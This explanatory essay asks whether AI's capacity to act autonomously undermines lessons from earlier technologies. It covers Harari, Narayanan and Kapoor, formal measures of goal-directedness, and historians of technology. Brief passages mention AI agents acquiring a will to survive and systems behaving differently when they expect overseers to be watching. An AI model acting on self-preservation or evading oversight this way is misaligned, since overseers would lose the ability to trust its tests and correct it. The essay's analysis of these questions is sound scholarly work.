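# Does AI's capacity to act on its own break the lessons of earlier technologies?

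## The claim that AI breaks with earlier technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of an economy ends up using it, as happened with steam power, electricity and computing. Much of what people expect from new technology comes from these cases, for instance that the gains take decades to arrive, or that the early alarms look overdone in hindsight. Advanced artificial intelligence may be the next general-purpose technology, but the comparison with earlier ones may fail because an AI system, unlike a steam engine, might have goals of its own.

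Most of the systems in dispute run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer questions, write code or draft a plan, but on its own it only produces output. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to software that lets it act on other systems and take many steps without a person approving each one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a cycle in which the agent assesses the situation, acts, observes what happened and reassesses. They also insist on looking at the whole deployed service, because its permissions determine much of what the agent can do. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot directly alter the records, however capable the underlying model is.

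The dispute matters most for catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of a civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki use "existential" only for irreversible outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A disaster on that scale from which people recover is catastrophic but not existential.

### Harari's knife

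The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known version of the claim that AI breaks with earlier technologies, and his wording has become stronger over time. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reported his remarks at a London technology festival, where he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". He contrasted it with the atom bomb, saying that a human being made the decision to bomb Hiroshima. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he described AI as an agent rather than just another tool. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he says that a person can choose whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but that AI is a knife that can make that choice itself.

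Harari repeated the point in October 2026, in a conversation extracted in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), and complained that people usually compare AI to earlier technologies to play down its importance or danger. Nuclear energy can provide cheap electricity or kill millions, but humans decide which. He also said that people still control AI for now, so his claim is mostly about where the technology is going.

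In his Davos speech, Harari makes a more exact version of the argument, about corporations. Many legal systems treat a corporation as a person that can own property and sue. Harari calls this a legal fiction, because human executives, shareholders or trustees make the corporation's decisions. He argues that an AI system will soon be able to manage the bank account, file the lawsuit and run the corporation without a human making the decisions.

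"Deciding by itself" can mean different things. A thermostat turns on the heating without anyone's approval, but nobody thinks it wants anything the householder doesn't. The knife that chooses murder acts without approval and also pursues an end its owner never gave it. Only the pursuit of such an end would set AI apart from earlier technologies. Harari does make a claim that strong. He said at Davos that the last four years had shown that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, but he named no experiment, so the claim still has to be shown.

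Harari also draws on history. He warned his Davos audience with the story of Vortigern, the British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots and then lost the country to them, though he said the story was part myth. In 2023, according to Taylor, he conceded that steam engines and aeroplanes had drawn similar warnings and that things had turned out all right "in the end". But he argued that this took a century or more of failed experiments, which humanity might not survive this time. He therefore treats the early failures with past technologies as a lesson for AI, but takes no reassurance from their eventual success. This position is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that "nothing like this has happened before".

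### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. A "normal" technology can still have major effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They reject the idea that AI is an agent that shapes its own future.

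Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how general-purpose technologies spread. Inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them and adapting organisations to them are separate processes, and each has its own limit on speed. They cite the economic historian Paul David on electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, the gains from electric dynamos hardly appeared in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same pattern starting with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

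A few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separated two arguments that readers had run together. Their economic case concerns slow adoption. Their safety case is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the aims its developers intend. A reader can accept either case and reject the other. The present question depends almost entirely on the safety case, which is also the bolder of the two, since they write that such control does not even seem particularly hard.

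Their position has since shifted. The 2025 guide extends the thesis to a future in which AI improves its own capabilities, on the ground that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were founding a research organisation to measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and institutions to set the pace of social change, and they treat alignment as one defence among many. Because of Narayanan's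 exception, the framework offers only limited reassurance to anyone who expects the discontinuity soon.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be nearly right about the labour market of 2035 but denies that this settles anything. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. It also disputes the comparison with electricity, because every earlier technology complemented human thought while AI emulates it. The point about adoption seems right to the extent that factories' forty-year delay in adopting the dynamo doesn't show what a dynamo is. The contrast between complementing and emulating is shakier, as the reply's own chess example shows. Chess programs took over a piece of human thinking decades ago. They lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996, beat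 him in 1997, and by the reply's reckoning no longer benefited from a human partner by about 2013. Yet they have done nothing beyond winning games, which suggests that a program can outperform people at a thinking task without having aims of its own.

The public debate remains unsettled. On the day The Nerve printed Harari's remarks, the journalist Ezra Klein released *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, promoted as a discussion of whether analogies with past technologies still hold.

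### What agency requires, and what is old about AI

Another objection concerns Harari's choice of words. He told an American television audience that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025) replied in *AI is not an agent* that agency takes more than making choices. An agent also acts with forethought and intention, corrects its own conduct as it goes (which she calls self-reactiveness) and reflects on itself. She writes that machines currently cannot do these things. She distinguishes talk of AI as a competitor, as a collaborator and as a tool, and thinks only the last keeps responsibility where it belongs. She argues that talk of AI as a rival appears to give agency to machines but in fact gives it to the people who design and control them.

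The warning about responsibility is a good one, but it is a weaker argument against Harari than it seems, because he does not claim that AI has an inner life. At Davos he said that AIs obviously are not persons, and that there is no evidence they feel anything. A system could fail every one of Margaryan's tests, as she intends them, and still keep selecting whatever actions serve some end that its developers never meant it to have. The danger Harari describes requires only an "agent" in this thinner sense, a system that selects actions by how well they serve an end given its picture of the world. Margaryan's claim is also limited to what machines "currently" cannot do, which gives no assurance about more advanced ones.

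Drawing on engineering history, Sienicki and Sienicki find the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology "difficult to sustain". Automated planning, adaptive control, learning from feedback and software that copies itself all have long histories, and AI's part in designing new technology has forerunners in simulation and computer-aided design. They see the combination of functions as new. One general model can respond to context, plan, operate other software, keep a memory and run repeatedly, across a far wider range of tasks than any older system, and developers can join these functions together fairly easily.

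The two do not mean this continuity to be reassuring. They write about it in the middle of a long analysis of how AI could contribute to human extinction, and they hold that a catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility. If each ingredient is old, engineers have experience with each one, but they have much less experience with all of them at once in a system that can turn from one task to another. The record of the separate ingredients may therefore be a misleading guide to how the combined system will behave.

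### The argument in steps

Harari's remarks suggest an argument that he never lays out in full. It runs:

1. Past technologies stayed instruments: their effects followed from what people chose to do with them.
2. Advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, meaning ends that no developer or user intended.
3. The lessons of past technologies hold only for instruments.

Conclusion: those lessons do not apply to advanced AI.

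The conclusion rests on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 supports premise 3, because if every case in the record was an instrument, the record has no direct evidence about anything else. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that a system with a goal of its own will get to act on it. Narrow permissions or alert overseers might prevent that, and the system's effects would then still follow from what people chose. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect deny the unstated premise, since they are confident that AI can be controlled without being aligned. One can therefore agree with Harari about AI's goals and with Narayanan and Kapoor about its prospects.

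Suppose only premise 1 is false, and some earlier technology did escape human decision. Then that technology was not an instrument, and premise 3 loses its main support. Lessons from steam engines might still not apply to AI, but lessons from that technology would be the most relevant evidence, even if they are discouraging.

If premise 2 is false, the argument gives no reason to set aside any lesson of earlier technologies. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt the premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they trace the idea of a superintelligence with its own interests and goals to the science fiction of the 1990s. That origin doesn't settle whether the idea is wrong. AI could also be dangerous even if premise 2 is false, because people can do terrible things with a tool that obeys them, and the history of chemical weapons would then apply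 to AI in full. The premise may also be true of some AI systems, such as an agent with access to a company's accounts, and false of others, such as a translation program.

Premise 3 looks the weakest of the three as a general statement. David's finding about electrification depended on owners having to rebuild their factories, and it would have held even if dynamos had goals of their own, as long as the rebuilding was still necessary. That lesson should therefore carry over to an AI system with its own goals if the system reaches the economy through firms that people run. It does not apply to Harari's corporation without executives. Other lessons may depend on the technology having no goals, such as the expectation that a machine will not work around the safeguards people put on it. If premise 3 holds for only some lessons, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that some lessons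 do not apply to some AI systems. That conclusion is much harder to dispute, but it does not specify which lessons or which systems.

A lesson from past technologies applies to an AI system when the conditions that made it true of them also hold for that system. Judging this takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to separate "agency" into autonomy, goal-directedness, replication and strategic adaptation, since a system can have one without the others. One can then check whether humans really made the decisions when using past technologies, and look at the nearest precedents: companies, bureaucracies, markets, fast automated systems and computer worms, all of which had some of these properties. The next step is to examine the evidence on whether present AI systems pursue goals of their own and whether developers have to build them as agents at all. The last is to sort the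 lessons by what each one assumes and decide how much weight to still give the historical record in a particular case.

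## Four properties to judge separately

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists mean different things by "agent", so two people can agree on everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Four narrower questions avoid this problem. Does the system act without anyone's approval? Does it still reach the same end when conditions change? Does it copy itself? Does it respond to people trying to stop it?

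*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides agency differently, into seven capacities that each vary by degree, including learning, planning and the ability to represent one's surroundings. On this account, a sponge larva has a little agency because it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust gathers. The seven capacities include autonomy and goal-directedness but not replication or strategic adaptation. A comparison with earlier technologies needs those two as well, because they affect how hard something is to stop once it is loose.

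### Definitions and tests

Autonomy means operating without a person deciding on or approving each action before it takes effect. A landmine has autonomy in this sense. A soldier decides where to bury it, but nobody decides that it will go off under a particular truck eleven years later. It has none of the other three properties. It stays where it is if the traffic moves to another road, it doesn't make more mines, and an ordinary mine does nothing different when a clearance team arrives.

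Goal-directedness means adjusting behaviour to changing conditions so as to reach the same end. One can test for it by blocking the usual route to the supposed end and seeing whether the system gets there another way. A thermostat passes at the lowest level. If someone opens a window in January, it runs the boiler for longer and the room returns to 20 degrees, but running the boiler is all it can do. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes a richer case, an animal that seeks food in many different ways in response to different sensory inputs. He doubts that physiology would reveal what those behaviours have in common, though we can state it by saying that the animal is looking for food.

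A system can also be goal-directed without being autonomous. A car's navigation software works out a new route to the same address whenever the driver misses a turning, but the driver still steers the car.

Replication means producing working copies of oneself that can produce further copies. An observer should count generations, because a machine that makes a million copies of something else doesn't replicate, and neither does one whose copies can't copy themselves. Introduced species are a familiar example. Traders and gardeners carried water hyacinth, a floating plant from South America, to other continents for its flowers. Each plant sends out runners that grow into new plants, and by the 1990s it had covered large parts of Lake Victoria. It spreads without any plan, and it grows the same way whether or not people are pulling it out.

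Strategic adaptation means changing behaviour in response to what opponents or overseers do, or are expected to do. The test is whether a system's behaviour changes when only the opponent's conduct, or what the system has reason to expect of the opponent, is altered. If customs officers announce that they will search every lorry at one port from next month, a smuggler who hears of this will use another port, probably before the searches start. Replication, meaning the making of working copies, plays no part in this.

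The four properties are not fully independent. Strategic adaptation seems to require some goal-directedness, since a response to an opponent is only strategic if it serves a goal. But a system can be goal-directed without adapting strategically, as the thermostat shows.

Bacteria replicate, and a population of them can become resistant to an antibiotic without any single bacterium changing its behaviour or preparing for the drug. In a large population, a few bacteria carry, by chance, a gene that lets them survive the antibiotic. The drug kills the others, the survivors divide, and eventually most of the population carries the gene. If a hospital announces that it will switch antibiotics next month, the bacteria don't react until the new drug arrives, whereas the smuggler would have used the month to prepare. Some bacteria do switch on a protective enzyme when they meet an antibiotic, but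 that is a ready-made reaction to a chemical and deserves a partial score at most.

So a long run of failed countermeasures doesn't show that a strategist was defeating them, because chance variation and selection can defeat a fixed defence, given enough copies. The distinction also affects which countermeasures work. Keeping plans secret helps against smugglers but makes no difference to bacteria. Giving several drugs at once helps against bacteria because one resistance gene is then no longer enough for them to survive.

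### What makes something an agent

Goal-directedness is harder to judge than the other three properties, because an observer can always invent a goal afterwards to explain what something did. For example, one could say that a falling stone has the goal of reaching the ground.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging such statements by how well they predict. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. The design stance is to assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further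 those wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this last way is an intentional system, and having beliefs is nothing more than being such a system.

Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that someone could say the lectern in his lecture room believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put comes true every time. He answered that this gives no predictive power that the audience didn't already have. With a chess computer, the intentional stance narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. On Dennett's view, an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then works is an objective fact. He treated the thermostat as about the poorest case worth discussing, partly because the same control mechanism could regulate the water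 in a tank or the speed of a train if connected differently.

Christian List developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit. His *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* sets out three conditions for agency. A system must have representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. For example, a person believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The conditions don't mention neurons or consciousness, so List can apply them to robots and companies as well as people. But a thermostat arguably meets all three with its sensor, dial and switch, so distinguishing it from Bennett's animal requires some measure of degree.

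Enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the activity of living bodies, are much stricter. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) require an agent to produce and maintain itself, to have norms that arise from that self-maintenance, and to be the source of its own interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar qualifies because its metabolism builds its membrane, sugar is good for it and poison bad for it because of how they affect its self-maintenance, and it propels itself. They argue that a language model doesn't qualify because people and machines maintain it, its training objective comes from outside, and it only reacts to prompts. They concede that the software that turns a model into an AI agent brings it somewhat closer to being the source of its own activity.

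This is a plausible account of what it takes to have a stake in one's own survival. But it is a poor guide to which systems will get round a safeguard, because it counts the bacterium as an agent but not an AI system that works unsupervised for a week. It also doesn't refute Harari's argument, because a system could acquire an unintended goal from an external source, such as a badly chosen training objective, without ever generating norms in the enactivist sense.

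### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Computer scientists have tried to turn these ideas into something an observer can calculate. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two hypotheses about a system. A device turns inputs into outputs by a rule, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An agent picks the outputs that best serve some goal. Each hypothesis gives a probability to the behaviour that the observer saw, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, converts these into a probability that the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues started from equal odds, which gives:

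$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device hypothesis fitted far better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. The agent hypothesis fitted better even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

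In one of their trials, the result depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing it as a device explained this path better than describing it as an agent with one fixed goal, but describing it as an agent that could switch goals explained the path better than either. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the resulting probability subjective. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because the device description, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature".

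In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method is based only on what a system actually did. Judged on behaviour alone, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might seem to want to stop the water. They instead define an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

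Their example of something that does adapt is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The mouse chooses a side but slips to the other one a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If someone now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, those figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left. A system can therefore also fail this test because it doesn't know about the change.

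The thermostat fails it. If its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would go on chilling a cold room. It adjusts to changes in the weather but not to changes in what its own actions do, which is a good reason to score it as only partly goal-directed. Kenton and colleagues add that designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't. The bacteria are similar, since selection changes the population while each bacterium may behave as it always did. The question is less settled for an AI agent, because one that reassesses after each step might adapt even though the model inside it stays fixed.

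MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a score instead of a yes or no. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, and U is a utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they serve the supposed goal. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, where Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information available at each decision and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The set Π<sub>U</sub> contains the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success. The formula finds the policy in that set that best predicts the system's decisions and measures how much better it predicts them than random guessing.

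For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is to its left or right and go towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy in the set also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average score for predicting the mouse is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing scores log 0.5, about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would get the maximum of 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the measure reflects how closely behaviour depends on the cheese, regardless of direction.

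In a larger grid, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by enlarging the target area, and the best policy's score fell. When many policies would succeed, success is weak evidence that a system was trying, so an observer learns little from seeing it get past easy obstacles.

As with any test of this kind, the score depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. If the chosen outcome is the system's own output, any system that always gives the same answer to the same input gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. If the system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also holds only for the circumstances of the test.

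### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard to the same door five times and gets round a different obstacle each time. The device hypothesis is that it follows a fixed rule, which would get it past any one obstacle with probability 0.25. The agent hypothesis is that it selects whatever route leads to the door, which would succeed with probability 0.9. A sceptical observer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the robot is an agent.

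Each success is 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6 times as probable if the robot is an agent. Five successes multiply together:

- likelihood ratio: 3.6⁵ ≈ 605
- new odds: 1/100 × 605 ≈ 6, or about 6 to 1 that the robot is an agent
- as a probability: about 86%

With the equal starting odds that Orseau and colleagues used, the answer would be 605 to 1. One failure in the five trials would have cut the ratio to about 22 and left the odds between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against.

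The result is even more sensitive to the 0.25. A simple rule such as "keep the wall on your left" might get the robot past most obstacles in a yard. If that rule works 60% of the time, each success multiplies the odds by only 1.5, five successes multiply them by 7.6, and the odds are still about 13 to 1 against. The multiplication also assumes that the trials are independent. If all five obstacles were crates in roughly the same spot, they would amount to something closer to one trial than five, and one success moves the odds only to about 28 to 1 against. So it is worth finding obstacles that differ from one another and that would defeat any simple rule the observer can think of.

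At 6 to 1, the observer has good reason to predict the robot's next move by asking what would get it to the door, but this is a claim only about behaviour. Dennett wrote in his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that a system predictable in this way is an intentional system "whatever its innards", and the calculation doesn't depend on the innards either. It gives no evidence that the robot is conscious or feels anything about the door, and it doesn't show that the robot contains a map of the yard or a stored goal. Dennett did think that behaviour limits what can be inside, since fewer internal arrangements would let a system cope with more varied situations, but five obstacles in one yard are not very varied. Someone would have to look inside the robot to find out, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that methods for reading the workings of neural networks were still at a very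 early stage when they wrote.

The calculation also doesn't show where the goal came from. The owner presumably told the robot to go to that door, so the goal would not be the robot's own even if the odds were a million to one.

### Scoring a system

A robot that scores well on obstacles may still need a person to approve each trip, so a single score isn't enough. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead rates systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 3 for both when it has access to tools. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, also gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game. The ratings apply to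 a system as it is set up, and they can change when it gets new tools.

Two differences matter for comparisons with the past. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale partly counts how many tasks a system can do alone, which would put a landmine near the bottom. But a landmine can kill someone with one unapproved action, so autonomy scores here are better based only on the approval a system needs to act, with the range of tasks noted separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles also omit replication and responses to opponents.

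Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which makes eight combinations. A company is an uncontroversial case of collective, legal, non-human agency. An AI system that the law held liable for its own acts would have individual, legal, non-human agency, which Fourie classes as controversial. The typology is useful because it separates legal standing from moral standing, so a court could deal with an AI system without first deciding whether it has intentions. Legal standing is also separate from the four properties, since a dormant company with no staff is a legal person even though it does nothing.

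The table below gives a standard for each score and leaves the last column blank for the system in question.

| Property | None | Partial | Full | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person decides or approves every action | A person approves some actions but not others | Nobody decides or approves individual actions | |
| Goal-directedness | Responds in the same way whether or not it reaches the end | Corrects for expected disturbances by a fixed response | Finds new routes when the usual one fails or its actions have different effects | |
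| Replication | Makes no copies of itself | Makes copies that need a person's help to work or to copy themselves again | Makes working copies that go on to make more without help | |
| Strategic adaptation | Behaves in the same way whatever opponents do | Has ready-made reactions to particular countermeasures | Responds to new countermeasures, or acts before expected ones arrive | |

The most common mistake is probably to treat speed or complexity as a sign of purpose. Lightning is fast, branching and hard to predict, and an electrician once told Dennett that it always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked. None of this justifies rating its goal-directedness above "none". People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook purpose because a system is mechanical. Part of AlphaGo is a network that only reacts to the position in front of it, and a full mechanical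 description would be an enormous list of numbers, yet Orseau and colleagues note that it is easy to say that it wants to win at Go.

It is also easy to score the wrong thing. A bacterium gets different scores from a population of bacteria, and a thermostat gets different scores from the firm that designs it. With AI, the usual mistake is to score the model instead of the whole deployed service.

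People tend to assume that a system that scores high on one property also scores high on the others. When they hear that a weapon or a trading program acts without approval, they assume that it must be pursuing a goal, but a landmine acts without approval and pursues nothing. They also take a full score for goal-directedness to mean that the system has a goal of its own. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify the end goals of most AI systems, and a system can relentlessly pursue a goal that somebody gave it. Showing that any present system has goals that nobody gave it would take separate evidence.

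Finally, "none" should mean that someone ran the test and the system showed nothing. If nobody has run it, the cell should stay blank. Strategic adaptation needs particular care because a system that adapts to its overseers may behave differently when it expects them to be watching. Unless the observer can test the system when it doesn't expect a test, they can't tell from a clean result whether it is harmless or just being careful while it expects to be watched.

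## Whether earlier technologies stayed under human decision

The argument's first premise is that past technologies remained tools whose effects followed from how people chose to use them. Critics of technology have disputed this since the age of steam. They argue that technology as a whole develops by its own logic and escapes human direction, a view scholars call the autonomous technology thesis. Most of them do not claim that any machine has a will. If they are right, people were losing control of technology long before AI, and those earlier cases are evidence of what losing control is like.

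### Butler, Ellul and Winner

An early version of this argument appeared in June 1863, in a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines* described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals. Butler argued that people drove this development by keeping and improving the most useful machines, much as natural selection works on animals. He expected people to become something like the machines' horses and dogs, well treated because machines would need someone to build, feed and repair them. The letter is partly a joke, but its ending makes a real argument. Butler urged his readers to destroy every machine, and added that if they found this impossible, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

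Being unable to give up machines doesn't prove that they control people. People in 1863 couldn't have given up wheat either, and wheat didn't control their lives. Dependence rules out doing without something but may leave every other option open. Butler was more perceptive about reproduction. He saw that machines could not multiply without people, which would earn them only a partial score for replication, but he thought people might one day give them that ability because "man's interest lies in that direction".

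In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about what he called technique. *The Sociology of Technique*, a scholarly account of his work, defines this as the rational method for reaching an organisation's goals as efficiently as current technology and organisation allow. Examples include an assembly line, an army's supply service and an advertising campaign. Ellul thought that organisational methods mattered more than machines, and that most of them came before the machines.

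Jacques Ellul called technique self-augmenting because it grows without anyone deciding that it should, as long as many people keep improving their own small part of it. New methods mostly combine old ones, so each addition increases what people can try next. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Methods also spread between fields, as when the joint-stock company, a financial invention, changed manufacturing and transport. And when one method causes trouble, people usually look for another method to deal with it.

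Ellul went further and denied that these people were really choosing. In his view, if everyone picks the most efficient method, comparing the methods already determines which one they pick. In a passage that the American political scientist Langdon Winner quotes in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Ellul calls the human being "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques". But someone has to choose how to measure efficiency. A hospital that minimises its cost per bed will run differently from one that minimises deaths. Ellul answered that ends such as happiness and justice had become too vague to guide anybody. That may well describe many institutions, but it means that people have stopped choosing, not that they are unable to choose.

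Winner himself is more cautious. He wrote that nobody was claiming that "the car literally drives itself". The car has a driver, but their relation is often not the one people expect between a tool and its user. His best example is the snowmobile, which he took from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of Skolt Sámi reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s the herders replaced dog sleds and skis with snowmobiles to work faster. They could now round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they stopped staying close to the animals in winter, and the tame herds went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families couldn't keep up with the cost of the machines and sold their reindeer, and a community of near equals soon became clearly unequal.

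The herders chose to buy snowmobiles, but nobody chose the changes that followed. Winner called this drift. Many technologies, each adopted for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated, and by the time the losers realize they have an interest to defend, the change has already happened. He also thought that people often failed to foresee effects because they didn't try. They could have predicted that cities would get louder, for instance. But modern societies had come to count on technology bringing unplanned benefits, and they accepted the harms that came with them.

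Drift leaves people's aims unchanged, but they do change under what Winner calls reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". American colleges, for example, relied on entrance tests that a computer could mark, so the tests measured only what a student could show by filling in squares with a pencil. Teachers warned the testing organisation that if it didn't require writing, schools wouldn't value writing. On a larger scale, people who want to get about come to want a car, and then to support all the roads, fuel supplies and repair shops that cars need.

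This is a more serious problem for premise 1 than Butler's or Ellul's arguments are. If the available technology shaped people's choices, saying that the effects followed from those choices doesn't explain much. But Winner offers no reliable way to tell reverse adaptation from people changing their minds. He mentions that soap came to seem a necessity only once industry could manufacture it, yet few people who are used to washing with soap would call that a loss of control. A fairer test is whether people still approve of the new aim once they see how they came to adopt it, and the teachers who complained about the tests plainly didn't.

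### Momentum and the historians' reply

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between Winner's and the ordinary view of tools. He thought that people can shape a technology most easily while it is young and that it becomes harder to change later, which he called technological momentum. An established electricity system includes power stations that investors have yet to pay off, engineers who trained on that equipment, university departments that train more of them, and officials used to regulating it. Most of these people want the system to keep growing in the same direction. *Electrification, Refrigerators, and the Social Construction of Technology* summarizes this as early choices constraining later ones.

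Hughes first worked out the idea in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. By the end of the First World War, the firm BASF had large plants and rare expertise for making chemicals at very high pressure. Its engineers looked for another use for them and settled on making petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel. In 1933 IG Farben, the group that BASF had joined, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government, an outcome nobody had planned when the first plants were built.

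Momentum in this sense comes from people with jobs, loans and skills to protect, not from a force inside the equipment. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a discussion of his main book, stresses that technology does not drive itself in Hughes's history.

Other historians and sociologists have argued that point much more strongly, repeatedly finding that what seemed necessary was chosen by particular people who had alternatives. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, surveyed this work and added his own comparison of London and Chicago early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single cheap electricity system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 utilities, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might use several kinds of electricity in a day. The cause was legislation, not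 British science or engineering. From 1882 Parliament had passed laws that kept suppliers within local government boundaries, some of them medieval, so that local authorities could regulate the suppliers or buy them.

Engineers also disagree about which design is best. Hughes describes how, when the United States was developing reactors to make plutonium in the Second World War, engineers at the chemical company DuPont preferred to cool them with gas, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and Eugene Wigner's proposal of water eventually won. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker similarly found that racers, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different kinds of early bicycle, and that people at the time couldn't tell which designs would last. *technological inevitability* (2008) extends the point to institutions, noting that the United States, Britain and France each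 handled their railways differently. The winning version tends to look inevitable afterwards, partly because histories of invention mostly cover the inventions that succeeded, as the historian David Edgerton complained.

These studies refute the claim that technology follows a single path. They are much weaker evidence against Winner, who never denied that people make choices. Identifiable people can make every decision without any of them deciding on the outcome. For example, nobody chose ten frequencies for London. The patchwork resulted from rules that Parliament wrote for other reasons and that the engineers' professional body objected to.

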